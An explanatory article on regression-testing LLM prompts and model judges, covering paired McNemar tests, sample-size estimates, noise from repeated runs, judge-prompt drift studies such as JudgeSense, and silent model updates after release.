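Commey ran two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a desktop computer at temperature zero. Each model attempted 30 cases in each of three tasks. The first task, extraction, was to turn material such as an invoice into JSON, a text format that programs can read. The second was to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them. The third was to follow instructions about format and refusals, such as writing a certain number of bullet points. A program checked every reply, and a case passed only if the reply passed every check.

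Commey compared five versions of the prompt:

- The baseline had instructions for the task and a minimal system prompt.
- The wrapper version added a short text about following instructions.
- The generic-rules version added general-purpose rules to the end of the user prompt.
- The full version added a longer system prompt with stricter rules about output.
- The compatible version added general guidance that explicitly preserved each task's own requirements, such as replying only in JSON or using only the supplied sources.

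The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed.

| Task | Model | Baseline | Wrapper | Generic rules | Full | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Llama 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Extraction | Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Cited answers | Llama 3 | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Cited answers | Qwen 2.5 | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Instructions | Llama 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
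| Instructions | Qwen 2.5 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules increased Qwen's passes in extraction by 18 but reduced its passes in cited answers from 26 to 9. A team that tested only extraction would have seen only the improvement. The full version improved extraction even more, but reduced Qwen's passes in cited answers by ten.

The effect also depended on the model. The rules that made Qwen's cited answers much worse gave Llama 3 three more passes. Placement may have mattered too, since Qwen did worse on this task with rules at the end of the user prompt than with the full system prompt, while Llama 3 did better. But the two versions contained different text, so separating the effect of position from that of wording would require testing the same rules in both places.

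### What counted as a failure

In extraction, replies to the baseline prompt often put the JSON inside code formatting, added an explanation or had a malformed structure. An earlier version of the experiment gave the opposite result for Llama 3, which passed all 20 of the original extraction cases with the baseline prompt and 18 with an improved prompt. In that version, Commey's program accepted JSON with other text around it. The later version required the whole reply to be valid JSON, and Llama 3 failed every case with the baseline prompt.

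The stricter check is the most likely reason for the reversal. Before comparing prompts, a team should find out whether the software that receives the reply can handle extra text, because the choice of check can determine which prompt scores higher.

A reply failed the citation test if it had no citation marker, lacked an expected term from the source, or did not admit ignorance in the required way when the sources held no answer. Under the generic rules, the share of checks that Qwen passed fell from 90.7% to 51.2%. Those percentages are consistent with a total of 43 checks, which would mean that each of the 21 failed replies missed only one. Some of those replies may have been accurate but lacked a marker. A reply with a marker and the right term passed even if the source did not support what it said, so the test is better evidence of whether a model follows the citation format than of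 whether its answers are accurate.

Commey does not report which fault caused most of Qwen's losses, or why the rules had this effect. The compatible version tested whether an addition can do harm without contradicting the task. The number of cited answers fell by three for Llama 3 and by five for Qwen, which might suggest that it can, but differences this small need closer examination.

### Counting the cases that changed

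A tester can compare the two prompts case by case because both ran on the same 30 cases. A case that passed under the old prompt and fails under the new one is a loss, and the reverse is a gain. This paired comparison is more sensitive than comparing two separate samples, because a hard case is usually hard for both prompts and so does not distort the difference between them.

Commey's table gives only totals, but they limit how many losses and gains there could have been. Qwen failed four cited answers at baseline, so the generic rules can have fixed at most four. The net fall of 17 therefore means at least 17 losses, with no gains, and at most 21, with four gains. Commey has released the raw logs, so anyone can count the changes exactly.

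If the two prompts were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For 17 losses and no gains, the probability is

p = 2 × (1/2)¹⁷ ≈ 0.00002

The factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. For 21 losses and four gains, the calculation adds up the number of ways in which 25 tosses can produce zero, one, two, three or four gains:

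p = 2 × (1 + 25 + 300 + 2,300 + 12,650) / 2²⁵ ≈ 0.0009

Chance is an unlikely explanation in either case.

The exact test is conservative when few cases change. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to compare methods for suites of 15 to 100 cases and recommends a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. If Qwen's fall of five under the compatible version consisted of five losses and no gains, the exact test gives p = 0.06 and mid-p gives 0.03. If it consisted of nine losses and four gains, they give 0.27 and 0.18. The totals don't show how many cases changed in each direction, so they cannot settle whether the fall was more than chance.

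A p-value also doesn't measure the size of the effect. To estimate that, Arawjo recommends an interval devised by Bonett and Price, which adds one to the losses, one to the gains and two to the number of cases before estimating the difference. Qwen fell 57 percentage points under the generic rules. The 95% interval for that fall is about 34 to 72 points if there were 17 losses and no gains, or about 27 to 79 points if there were 21 losses and four gains.

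Many testers would instead use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing cases. Arawjo advises against it for small suites. On paired pass-or-fail results, every type of bootstrap interval contained the true difference less often than it should have, even with 100 cases. Some popular evaluation tools, including promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, give no measure of uncertainty.

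Commey's results allow 24 comparisons with a baseline. Only seven would pass the usual 5% threshold in the exact test however the changed cases split between losses and gains. Five of these are improvements in extraction, and the other two are Qwen's declines on cited answers under the generic rules and the full version. In the remaining 17, the totals differ by five cases or fewer, which is too small a net change to pass. All the differences in following instructions could therefore be due to chance, and so could all of Llama 3's differences on cited answers.

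### Cases that resemble each other

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but Commey's are not. The cited-answers suite began with 15 handwritten cases, and Commey expanded it to 30 with variants generated from templates. If a new rule causes the model to fail one case, it will probably cause it to fail another from the same template, so two such losses are weaker evidence than two losses on unrelated cases.

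Suppose the cases came in pairs that always changed together. Seventeen losses would then count as about eight independent ones, and p would rise from 0.00002 to about 0.008. Twenty-one losses and four gains would count as about ten and two, with p at about 0.04. Qwen's fall would still be hard to dismiss, but the evidence for it would be much weaker than in the first calculation.

Even a large benchmark can be too small to reliably detect the difference between two models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions. For four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models, the test had too few questions to reliably detect a difference of that size. This was true of six gaps when Kotawala allowed for the similarity of questions on the same subject.

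### How many cases a test needs

Before running a test, a team should decide how small a drop it needs to notice. The number of paired cases required depends on that drop, δ, and on the share of cases whose result changes in either direction, d. At the usual settings, Kotawala's formula comes to approximately

N ≈ (1.960 + 0.842)² × d / δ² ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

The first number in the brackets limits false alarms to 5% when the prompts are equally good. The second gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a real drop of size δ four times out of five. If 10% of results change, detecting a drop of 3 percentage points takes

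7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870 cases

With separate samples, the variation between cases no longer cancels out. For a drop from 80% to 77%, each prompt needs

7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900 cases

Without pairing, the team would have to write about 5,900 cases instead of 870. Kotawala compared paired and unpaired designs on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the number of cases needed by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction is larger in this example because the two prompts agree on 90% of the cases.

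| Share of results that change | Paired cases needed to detect a 3-point drop | Smallest drop that 200 paired cases reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 440 | 4.4 points |
| 10% | 870 | 6.3 points |
| 20% | 1,740 | 8.9 points |

A team can use a trial run to estimate the share of results that a prompt edit changes. As a rough guide, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared different models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference between two models' results was close to a × (1 − a), where a is a model's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, about 16% of results would change, and detecting a 3-point drop would take about 1,400 cases. Two versions of a prompt on the same model may well agree more often than two different models do.

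Many standard sample-size calculators are designed for separate samples, and a user who adjusts their output for pairing in the obvious way may end up with half the number of cases needed. In Kotawala's example of a 5-point gap, three of five common formulas and tools led to 515 cases instead of the correct 1,028.

Commey recommends suites of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change, but estimates that detecting a 5-point difference takes 400 to 600 cases. A suite of 200 will catch a collapse like Qwen's immediately, but it will usually miss a drop like the 3% Anthropic eventually measured for Claude Code's length limit.

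A test that finds no significant difference does not prove that an edit is safe. Suppose that, in 200 cases, a new prompt fails ten that the old one passed and passes ten that the old one failed. The two scores are identical, but the 95% Bonett–Price interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 4.6 points to a rise of the same size. A team that could not accept a 4-point drop would need to test more cases to rule one out.

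### Measuring the noise floor

Some results change even if nobody edits the prompt. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's API and to Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. For comparison, Nicholson also made small wording changes, such as swapping in synonyms. The table shows the number of distinct replies divided by the number of runs.

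| Condition | gpt-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, temperature 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Reworded prompt, temperature 0 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Same prompt, temperature 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reworded prompt, temperature 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In 30 runs, a score of 0.24 means the model produced about seven different texts. The score does not show how often each text appeared, and one text could account for 24 of the 30 runs or for only ten. It therefore does not support Nicholson's interpretation that the model gave a different reply about a quarter of the time. Thirty identical replies would score 0.03, so the local model was quite close to perfect repeatability.

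At temperature 0.7, almost every reply changed whether or not the prompt was reworded, so a tester would learn nothing about an edit from seeing that the text had changed. Rerunning the same prompt at that temperature changed the wording of gpt-4o-mini's replies more than rewording the prompt did at temperature zero. On a measure of shared vocabulary where identical replies score 1, rerunning averaged 0.52 and rewording averaged 0.63.

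Nicholson measured wording, but two differently worded replies can both be correct. The relevant measure for a prompt test is how often a case switches between passing and failing, which a team can find by running the old prompt twice on its suite and counting the switches. The result depends on the team's setup. In the first version of Commey's experiment, all five runs of each case on the desktop computer gave identical outputs. With hosted models, repeated runs can change accuracy by a few points, according to research cited in *M-GATE* (2026), a study of language benchmarks. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

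A paired test can handle this noise if teams run both prompts afresh, since random switching between pass and fail then produces about as many gains as losses. Teams often save the old prompt's results instead and compare each new version with them. This is risky if the suite consists of cases that the old prompt passed, because random switching can then only produce losses.

If a suite has 200 such cases, each with a true 98% chance of passing, about four will fail when the team reruns the unchanged prompt. No case can improve, because every saved result is a pass. Six or more will fail in about one rerun in five, and the exact test will then show a significant regression although nothing has changed.

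### Running each case several times

Repeated runs also make a test more sensitive. Wang distinguishes between noise from variation in a model's answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs reduces only the noise from varying answers, but this was usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons.

Wang's example compares two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. With one run per problem and no pairing, the difference between their scores must reach 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over repeated runs lowers that threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

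Running each test case several times can save a team from having to write many more cases. Suppose that 10% of results change between two prompts, but only because some borderline cases pass on one run and fail on the next. Running each of 200 cases five times under each prompt, instead of once, would lower the smallest reliably detectable drop from 6.3 points to 2.8. That takes 2,000 requests, slightly more than the 1,740 needed to run 870 cases once under each prompt, but the team has 670 fewer cases to write. Each case then has an average score instead of a pass or a fail, so the McNemar test no longer applies and the team would use a paired t-test or a similar method.

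Repeating the same test helps less when the prompt edit, rather than random variation, causes the changes. If a new rule always breaks the same ten questions, every run will show the same ten failures, and the team can learn how common such failures are only by testing more questions.

Testers sometimes set the temperature to zero to avoid repeated runs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, describes an objection to this by the researcher Miller. In a true-or-false example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the variance from 1/12 to 1/4. These figures fit a set of questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, averaging many runs recovers each chance, and the chances have a variance of 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always passes a question it had a 52% chance of getting right and always fails one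 it had a 48% chance of getting right. The results are then all 0 or 1, with a variance of 1/4, and running the questions again cannot reduce it.

Testing at temperature zero can also change the average score. A company whose assistant runs at temperature 0.7 should therefore test it at 0.7, with several runs per case.

### What belongs in a regression suite

A regression suite should cover the product's ordinary work and its known failures. Zhou recommends a small, fixed set of high-value cases on facts, policy, privacy and bias. The set should run automatically whenever the model, a prompt template or the method of ranking retrieved documents changes, and after major updates to the documents. The checks should detect breaches of specific requirements, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, without requiring identical text.

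The mix of test cases should match what users ask. In an example from Commey, a shop's test suite is 40% questions about orders, 25% about returns, 20% about products, 10% complaints and 5% off-topic requests. Real conversations are a better guide to these proportions than the team's guesses, and they include phrasings nobody on the team would have written.

Random sampling from conversations will miss rare but important cases, so the team has to add those itself. Commey recommends pairs of similar questions with different correct answers, such as how to return a damaged item and how to return one that the customer no longer wants. If a prompt edit made the assistant merge the two policies, it would answer one of the questions wrongly. The suite also needs questions that the supplied documents cannot answer, requests that the assistant should refuse, and multi-turn conversations, because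 some faults appear only after the first reply.

When a failure reaches customers, the team should add it to the suite, along with a few independent variations and a note of where it came from. The retailer whose fraud rule caused problems for gift recipients would add several messages from recipients in different situations. Ten copies of the same message with different names would add little, for the same reason that Commey's template cases added little.

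Each case also needs a check that matches the requirement. If a model judges the responses, its errors can distort a comparison between prompts. The team should store the cases under version control with the prompt and review the expected answers regularly. For example, if a store cuts its return period for electronics from 30 days to 14, a test suite that still has 30 days as the expected answer will fail the correct prompt and pass the outdated one.

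If an assistant makes a serious error, such as misstating a customer's legal rights, the team should investigate even a single case without waiting for a statistically significant result. A perfect test score also doesn't rule out failures. Qwen passed all 30 extraction cases, but Commey's 95% interval for its true pass rate extends down to 89%.

### Reporting results by task

An average over the whole suite would have hidden most of what Commey found. Qwen passed 48 of 90 cases under the generic rules and 50 with the baseline, a small difference, even though the edit greatly changed its extraction results and made its cited answers much worse.

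In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real edits. They tested two prompt changes made by the developers of mini-swe-agent, an open-source coding agent. They ran the old and new versions with Devstral Small 2, an open-weight model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

The first edit looks like a clarification. It renamed the command for submitting finished work, told the model to use it only after completing all reading, editing and testing, and warned that no further work was possible afterwards. With the edit, the share of issues that the agent resolved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, a net loss of 29 issues. By the paired test, that drop is statistically significant unless over 40% of the issues switched between resolved and unresolved.

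The second edit replaced a strict text format for commands with direct tool calls, and the success rate rose from 37.8% to 62.4%. Muse and colleagues had divided the issues into 60 groups, based on how the agent behaved and whether it succeeded under the old prompt. Despite the overall gain, results got worse in 12 of the groups.

Some of those 12 regressions may be noise. The groups were small, with a minimum of five issues, and Muse and colleagues counted any increase in failures as a regression. They also formed the groups partly from the old prompt's results, so a group in which every issue had succeeded could only stay the same or get worse. Developers can still use results by group to see where to look for problems, which they can't do with a single average.

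Dividing a suite by task makes drops harder to detect. If 200 cases cover five tasks equally, each task has 40, and the exact test cannot detect a drop of fewer than six cases, or 15 percentage points, in one task. Testing the five tasks separately at the 5% level also gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if the results are independent. A practical compromise is to run more cases of any task with a suspicious result and decide using the new cases alone.

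### Tuning a prompt to its tests

The winning score becomes a less reliable sign of a better prompt the more often a team uses the same suite to choose between prompts. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good wordings on 200 cases, and any two of them differ on 10% of the results. The highest-scoring wording will, on average, beat the group's mean by about 3 percentage points through luck alone. If the team releases that wording, customers will not see the improvement.

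The prompt can also become too specific to the test cases. Adding a rule for each failed case will raise the score without necessarily helping with other questions. At the extreme, someone pastes a test case into the prompt as an example, and the suite then measures little more than copying. Having one person write both the prompts and the tests is a milder risk. Commey designed the tasks, prompts and checks for the experiment, acknowledges that this may have introduced bias, and recommends independently written prompts and unseen cases from real use.

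To avoid tuning a prompt to its test cases, teams usually divide the cases into two sets. The team uses the first freely while editing and runs the second only when it has a version it wants to release. Cases from the same template or about the same incident have to go into the same set, or the second will contain near-copies of what the team has already seen. If a prompt does well on the first set and poorly on the second, the team has probably tuned it to the first. Once the team has changed the prompt in response to failures in the second set, those cases belong with the first set, and the team needs new ones for the next release.

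## Model judges whose own instructions change

When a model judge grades a test suite, the score depends on the judge's prompt as well as the product's. Suppose a judge approves 86% of a shop assistant's replies in March. In April the team edits the assistant's prompt, and a colleague adds a line to the judge's prompt telling it to fail any reply without a delivery date. The score falls to 82% because the judge is now stricter. When the team regrades the saved March replies with the new judge prompt, only 79% pass, so the April replies score three points higher by the same standard.

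In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same set of about 1,500 assistant replies twice. The second prompt was stricter, with instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when undecided between two. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average helpfulness score fell by 0.152 and the average correctness score by 0.120. The average verbosity score rose by 0.025, so adding the same constant to every score would not have undone the change.

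Li's prompt deliberately set a stricter standard. An editor may also reword a judge's prompt without meaning to change the standard, and whether that is safe depends on how sensitive the judge is to wording. Hua and colleagues found that models appear less sensitive to wording when a judge scores their answers in place of rigid answer matching, but they did not measure the judge's sensitivity.

### How JudgeSense separates wording from noise

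Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items from existing collections with human labels. They reached the judges through six providers, but eight companies had trained them. There were four tasks:

- Factuality: decide whether a statement is correct (250 items).
- Coherence: rate a summary from 1 to 5 (250 items).
- Relevance: choose which of two passages better answers a query about COVID-19 (250 items).
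- Preference: choose the better of two chatbot replies (130 items).

Each item came with two instructions that differed only in wording. For example, one factuality instruction was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Its partner was "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

Some disagreement between two wordings is only the judge's noise floor. To measure it, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent each item four times, twice with each wording. Their measure is

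effect of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement on identical wording

Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave 198 of the 250 summaries (79.2%) the same coherence rating under both wordings. When it received the same wording twice, its ratings agreed 99.8% of the time. Rewording therefore changed about one rating in five, and noise explains almost none of those changes.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's ratings agreed 67.0% of the time when the wording was identical and 61.6% of the time when it differed, a drop of 5.4 points. The drop was smaller than Haiku's, but this is weak evidence that DeepSeek is less sensitive to wording, because it changed a third of its ratings even when the wording stayed the same and so had less agreement to lose.

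The algebra shows how strong this masking can be. If a judge gives answer k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other, the expected difference for an item is

−½ × Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Suppose a change in wording lowers the probability of "yes" from 55% to 45%. If the judge picks its answer at random with those probabilities, the expected difference is −½ × (0.1² + 0.1²) = −0.01. If it always gives the more probable answer, the same shift in probabilities produces a difference of −1, because the answer switches from "yes" to "no" every time.

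Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore did not interpret a result if the judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. This excluded 11 of 98 results and raised the largest measured effect, the average fall on coherence, from 15.8 points to 18.1.

The formula also shows that the expected difference can never be positive. With enough data, almost any rewording will produce a statistically significant fall, so it is more useful to ask whether the fall is large enough to matter. The researchers set the threshold at 2 points, but only after seeing the first judge's results.

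### Which results survive

The table shows the average fall in agreement, in percentage points, after subtracting noise.

| Task | Judges (companies) | Average fall | 95% interval, resampling the test material | Approximate 95% interval, grouping judges by company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 (6) | 18.1 | 16.7 to 19.1 | 11 to 25 |
| Factuality | 24 (8) | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.7 | 2.9 to 8.5 |
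| Preference | 20 (7) | 4.5 | 4.0 to 6.6 | 1.6 to 7.4 |
| Relevance | 24 (8) | 3.4 | 3.0 to 4.6 | 1.0 to 5.8 |

The narrower intervals treat the judges as fixed and include only the uncertainty from the choice of documents and questions. They come from a separate calculation, whose averages differ from those in the table by up to 0.7 points. The wider intervals are calculated from the published standard errors and are the better guide to how another company's model might behave.

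Grouping by company matters because seven of the 25 judges are Alibaba's Qwen models. Models from one company tend to share training data and methods, so three Qwen models reacting the same way to a rewording are not three independent pieces of evidence. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted every judge as independent, the fall exceeded 2 points on all four tasks. When they grouped judges by company, they could establish this only for coherence and factuality. Preference narrowly missed the threshold. Its p-value of 0.042 would pass a single test at the 5% level, but the correction for testing four tasks required 0.025. A meaningful effect on preference and relevance remains possible.

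Much of the large effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a rating more ways to change. When the researchers counted only whether a rating was at least 4, the fall shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A team that needs only pass-or-fail verdicts can therefore make them steadier by asking the judge for a pass or a fail, but the judge can still drift some way towards the pass mark before any verdict changes.

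The study covers only English text and no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the 40 pairs of instructions ask for the same judgement. The results also depend on the software around the judge, so a team should test its judge in the setup where it will run. When Haiku graded the summaries in batches inside an agent program, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points.

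### Errors in the withdrawn first version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious faults. It had only 75 items, which the researchers had written into the program's code but described as coming from established benchmarks.

Most instructions asked whether a text was accurate, but one factuality instruction asked whether it contained errors, which reversed the meaning of the answers. A judge that correctly answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second appeared to contradict itself. The researchers realised that the fault was in the test, not the models, because verdicts changed at nearly the same rate for every judge.

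Another fault was that the correct text came first in every comparison of two texts, which hid instability. A judge that always answered "A" would have looked perfectly accurate and consistent. The new version presents each pair in both orders.

The rebuilt test had new faults before its release. The program that assigned instructions to items chose wordings that correlated with the correct answers, so the wording revealed the answer. Some chatbot replies also had contradictory labels, so a consistent judge would be marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items. The researchers found such faults by calculating how well a simple rule could score without understanding the text. A team can check its own test suite the same way, for example by calculating the score of a judge that approves every reply.

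The first version also claimed that the task affects stability more than the choice of judge does. That claim was based on three judges from one company, and the researchers retracted it when results from 25 judges showed that both matter about equally.

### Edits that change more than the wording

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) made larger edits to the prompt of an OpenAI judge, GPT-4.1, which compared two models' saved answers to 500 questions under eight sets of instructions. The judge's verdict on each question was a win for one model or a tie. Even with the same instructions, a fixed model version and a temperature of zero, rerunning the default setup changed the verdict on 21.2% of questions, though the overall score moved by only about a point.

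Yorke also subtracted the rate at which the judge disagreed with itself. Instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than this noise would explain, while the overall score barely moved. Asking for a verdict without reasoning, and dropping several related instructions, changed 41.6% of outcomes and lowered the score by 4.09 points. Most of the extra changes were new ties, which raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. A team that counts a tie as a failure would see its pass rate drop sharply for the same answers.

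Other evidence is mixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a second prompt changed the preferred answer in 5 of 20 cases, but it also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that a judge gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations after researchers changed the output format and asked for reasoning first. The other 24 verdicts changed in no clear direction.

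A judge can also respond too little to an edit. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for 1,000 health conversations, which should have reversed the verdicts. Only 16.8% of the verdicts changed as expected for replies written by one model, and 32.2% for replies written by another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty. Still, a team that tightens a rule in its judge's prompt should check that the judge applies the new rule.

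### A format experiment and three judge versions

The ICLR 2026 paper *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, by Yuchen Zhu, contains a more extreme but very small example. Zhu first varied the prompt that produced the outputs, comparing prompts that explicitly required an answer in three sections with prompts that only implied this requirement. Three models acted as judges, each grading outputs from the other two companies' models.

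The judges recorded a structural failure, meaning that the output lacked the required sections, in 8 of 48 gradings under the explicit prompts and 34 of 48 under the implicit prompts. The mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. Two judges graded each company's outputs, so each set of 48 gradings may cover only 24 separate outputs.

Zhu also compared three versions of ChatGPT's judge prompt on the same eight saved outputs, which Gemini had produced under the implicit prompts.

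| Version of the judge's prompt | Structural failures | Mean score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| v1 | 0 of 8 | 8 |
| v2 | 0 of 8 | 10 |

The exact McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.008 for eight changes in the same direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the eight outputs may have shared a layout that v0 rejected and v1 accepted, in which case they would count as roughly one independent case rather than eight. Results from one judge and one set of outputs also cannot show how often editing a judge's prompt has such a large effect.

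The second result weakens the first. The format experiment probably also used v0 as its judge prompt. If so, eight of the 34 failures disappear under v1, leaving 26 out of 48, still far more than under the explicit prompts. The scores cannot show which version was right, but a program that checked for the three sections could have.

### Keeping scores comparable

A team should give each combination of judge model and prompt its own version number and store that number with every score. The record should also include the settings and the program that reads the verdicts, because the program's rules can affect the results. In a debate experiment reported in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. They had not kept the raw replies, so they could not tell how much of the result came from that rule.

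When a judge's model or prompt changes, the team should regrade saved outputs with the old and new judges, running each at least twice to measure noise. The judge also needs the same evidence as before. If a shop's returns policy has since changed, a judge that reads the new policy will fail old replies that were correct at the time. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system at Meta that avoids part of this problem by giving all its judges facts from one versioned store.

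Scores from different judge versions should never be combined in a trend line or an average. Converting one version's scores to match another's may not help. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) kept the prompt fixed and had old and new versions of three models grade up to 300 research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, a shift that a conversion formula can largely correct on average. But Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a different, specific comment on each one. With that model, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

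If a new judge gives different outputs the same score, no formula can recover the differences from those scores. When Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt, the Mistral judge's scores spread out again, though much less than its predecessor's. A judge prompt that works with one model may therefore need rewriting for the next. Zhang and Yang propose auditing about 200 gradings before replacing a judge. If the scores have only shifted, the team can recalibrate them. If the ranking of the outputs has changed, the team must regrade them, and if most scores are identical, it should not use the new judge.

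Regrading shows that two judges differ, but it takes human labels to show which one is closer to the intended standard. Luo and Gao use a formula from medical testing. If a judge flags a share s of the bad replies and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, then

reported failure rate = f + (s − f) × true failure rate

Suppose 20% of an assistant's replies are bad. A judge that flags 80% of bad replies and 10% of good ones reports a failure rate of 24%. If a stricter prompt raises those shares to 90% and 25%, the reported rate for the same replies rises to 38%. If people label a sample of the replies, the team can estimate both shares for each version of the judge and use them to calculate the true rate of 20% in both cases. The estimates are rough. With 100 bad replies in the sample, a measured share of 80% is uncertain by about 8 points either way.

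The difference s − f is also a better check than simple agreement with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that simple agreement overstates a judge's ability because it ignores chance. If 90% of replies are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time, but its s − f is zero. Meta had used one group of judges for over a year before auditing it against carefully checked human labels. For failures caused by the assistant itself, s − f was −0.022, no better than guessing. It reached 0.550 by the last audit, after many changes to the judges, the guidelines and the human reviewers' training.

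The team can keep some of the labelled replies as a fixed set and regrade them regularly. Edits to the product cannot affect those replies, so a clear shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), regrading just 20 essays caught four of five shifts between model versions. The study also warns that averaging repeated gradings makes a score steadier but not more accurate.

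For requirements that a program can check, such as the three sections in Zhu's experiment, the team does not need a judge. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of long programming sessions, paired a judge's scores with fixed checks of this kind, so its conclusions did not rest on the judge alone. Exact checks need version numbers too, because a stricter check can reverse a result, as it probably did in Commey's experiment.

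## Monitoring after release

A prompt that passes every test before release can fail later, even if nobody has edited it. Customers may start asking about something the tests don't cover, such as a new product, or the provider may have changed the model. A team that tests only before release won't notice either change. *AI Assurance*, a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), therefore recommends continuing evaluation for as long as a product is in use. It treats one good result as weak evidence and weeks of good results on varied inputs as strong evidence.

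### What a model's name guarantees

A program that uses a hosted model names the model in each request. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer model at any time. Others refer to a snapshot, a dated version that should stay the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 while moving it through several versions. The paper scored nine providers on their public documentation and APIs. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could use to stay on one snapshot, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias pointed to. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in the provider's safety documents.

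Using a snapshot removes the most obvious source of change, but the provider still controls the safety filters, the default settings and the software that runs the model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports measurements of a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic says it does not update under the same name. One component of the measured bias halved over time, while a related one stayed exactly the same. The model also reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in every run of a later attempt to reproduce the June results.

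In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in startups with identical pitches but different founders. Only one of the four models tested in September 2025 was still available in the same way under its old name a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage it gave them had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Providers' notice periods for changing or retiring a model ranged from zero to six months.

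Other reports of silent changes are harder to assess. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on a dated snapshot of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, with opposite results. The difference is too large to be chance. The paper infers a silent update because its protocol and the model's name had not changed, but OpenAI has not confirmed one. Kirgis and colleagues, who compared ChatGPT's website with its API, also tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one API name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed within two months. That name was an alias, so OpenAI could change the model behind it.

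### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of this problem, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same prompts. The table combines results from the paper's first version and a later, expanded one.

| Test of GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising prime numbers (primes only) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
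| Telling primes from composite numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed its tests exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removal of the text around it | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion questions that the model answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

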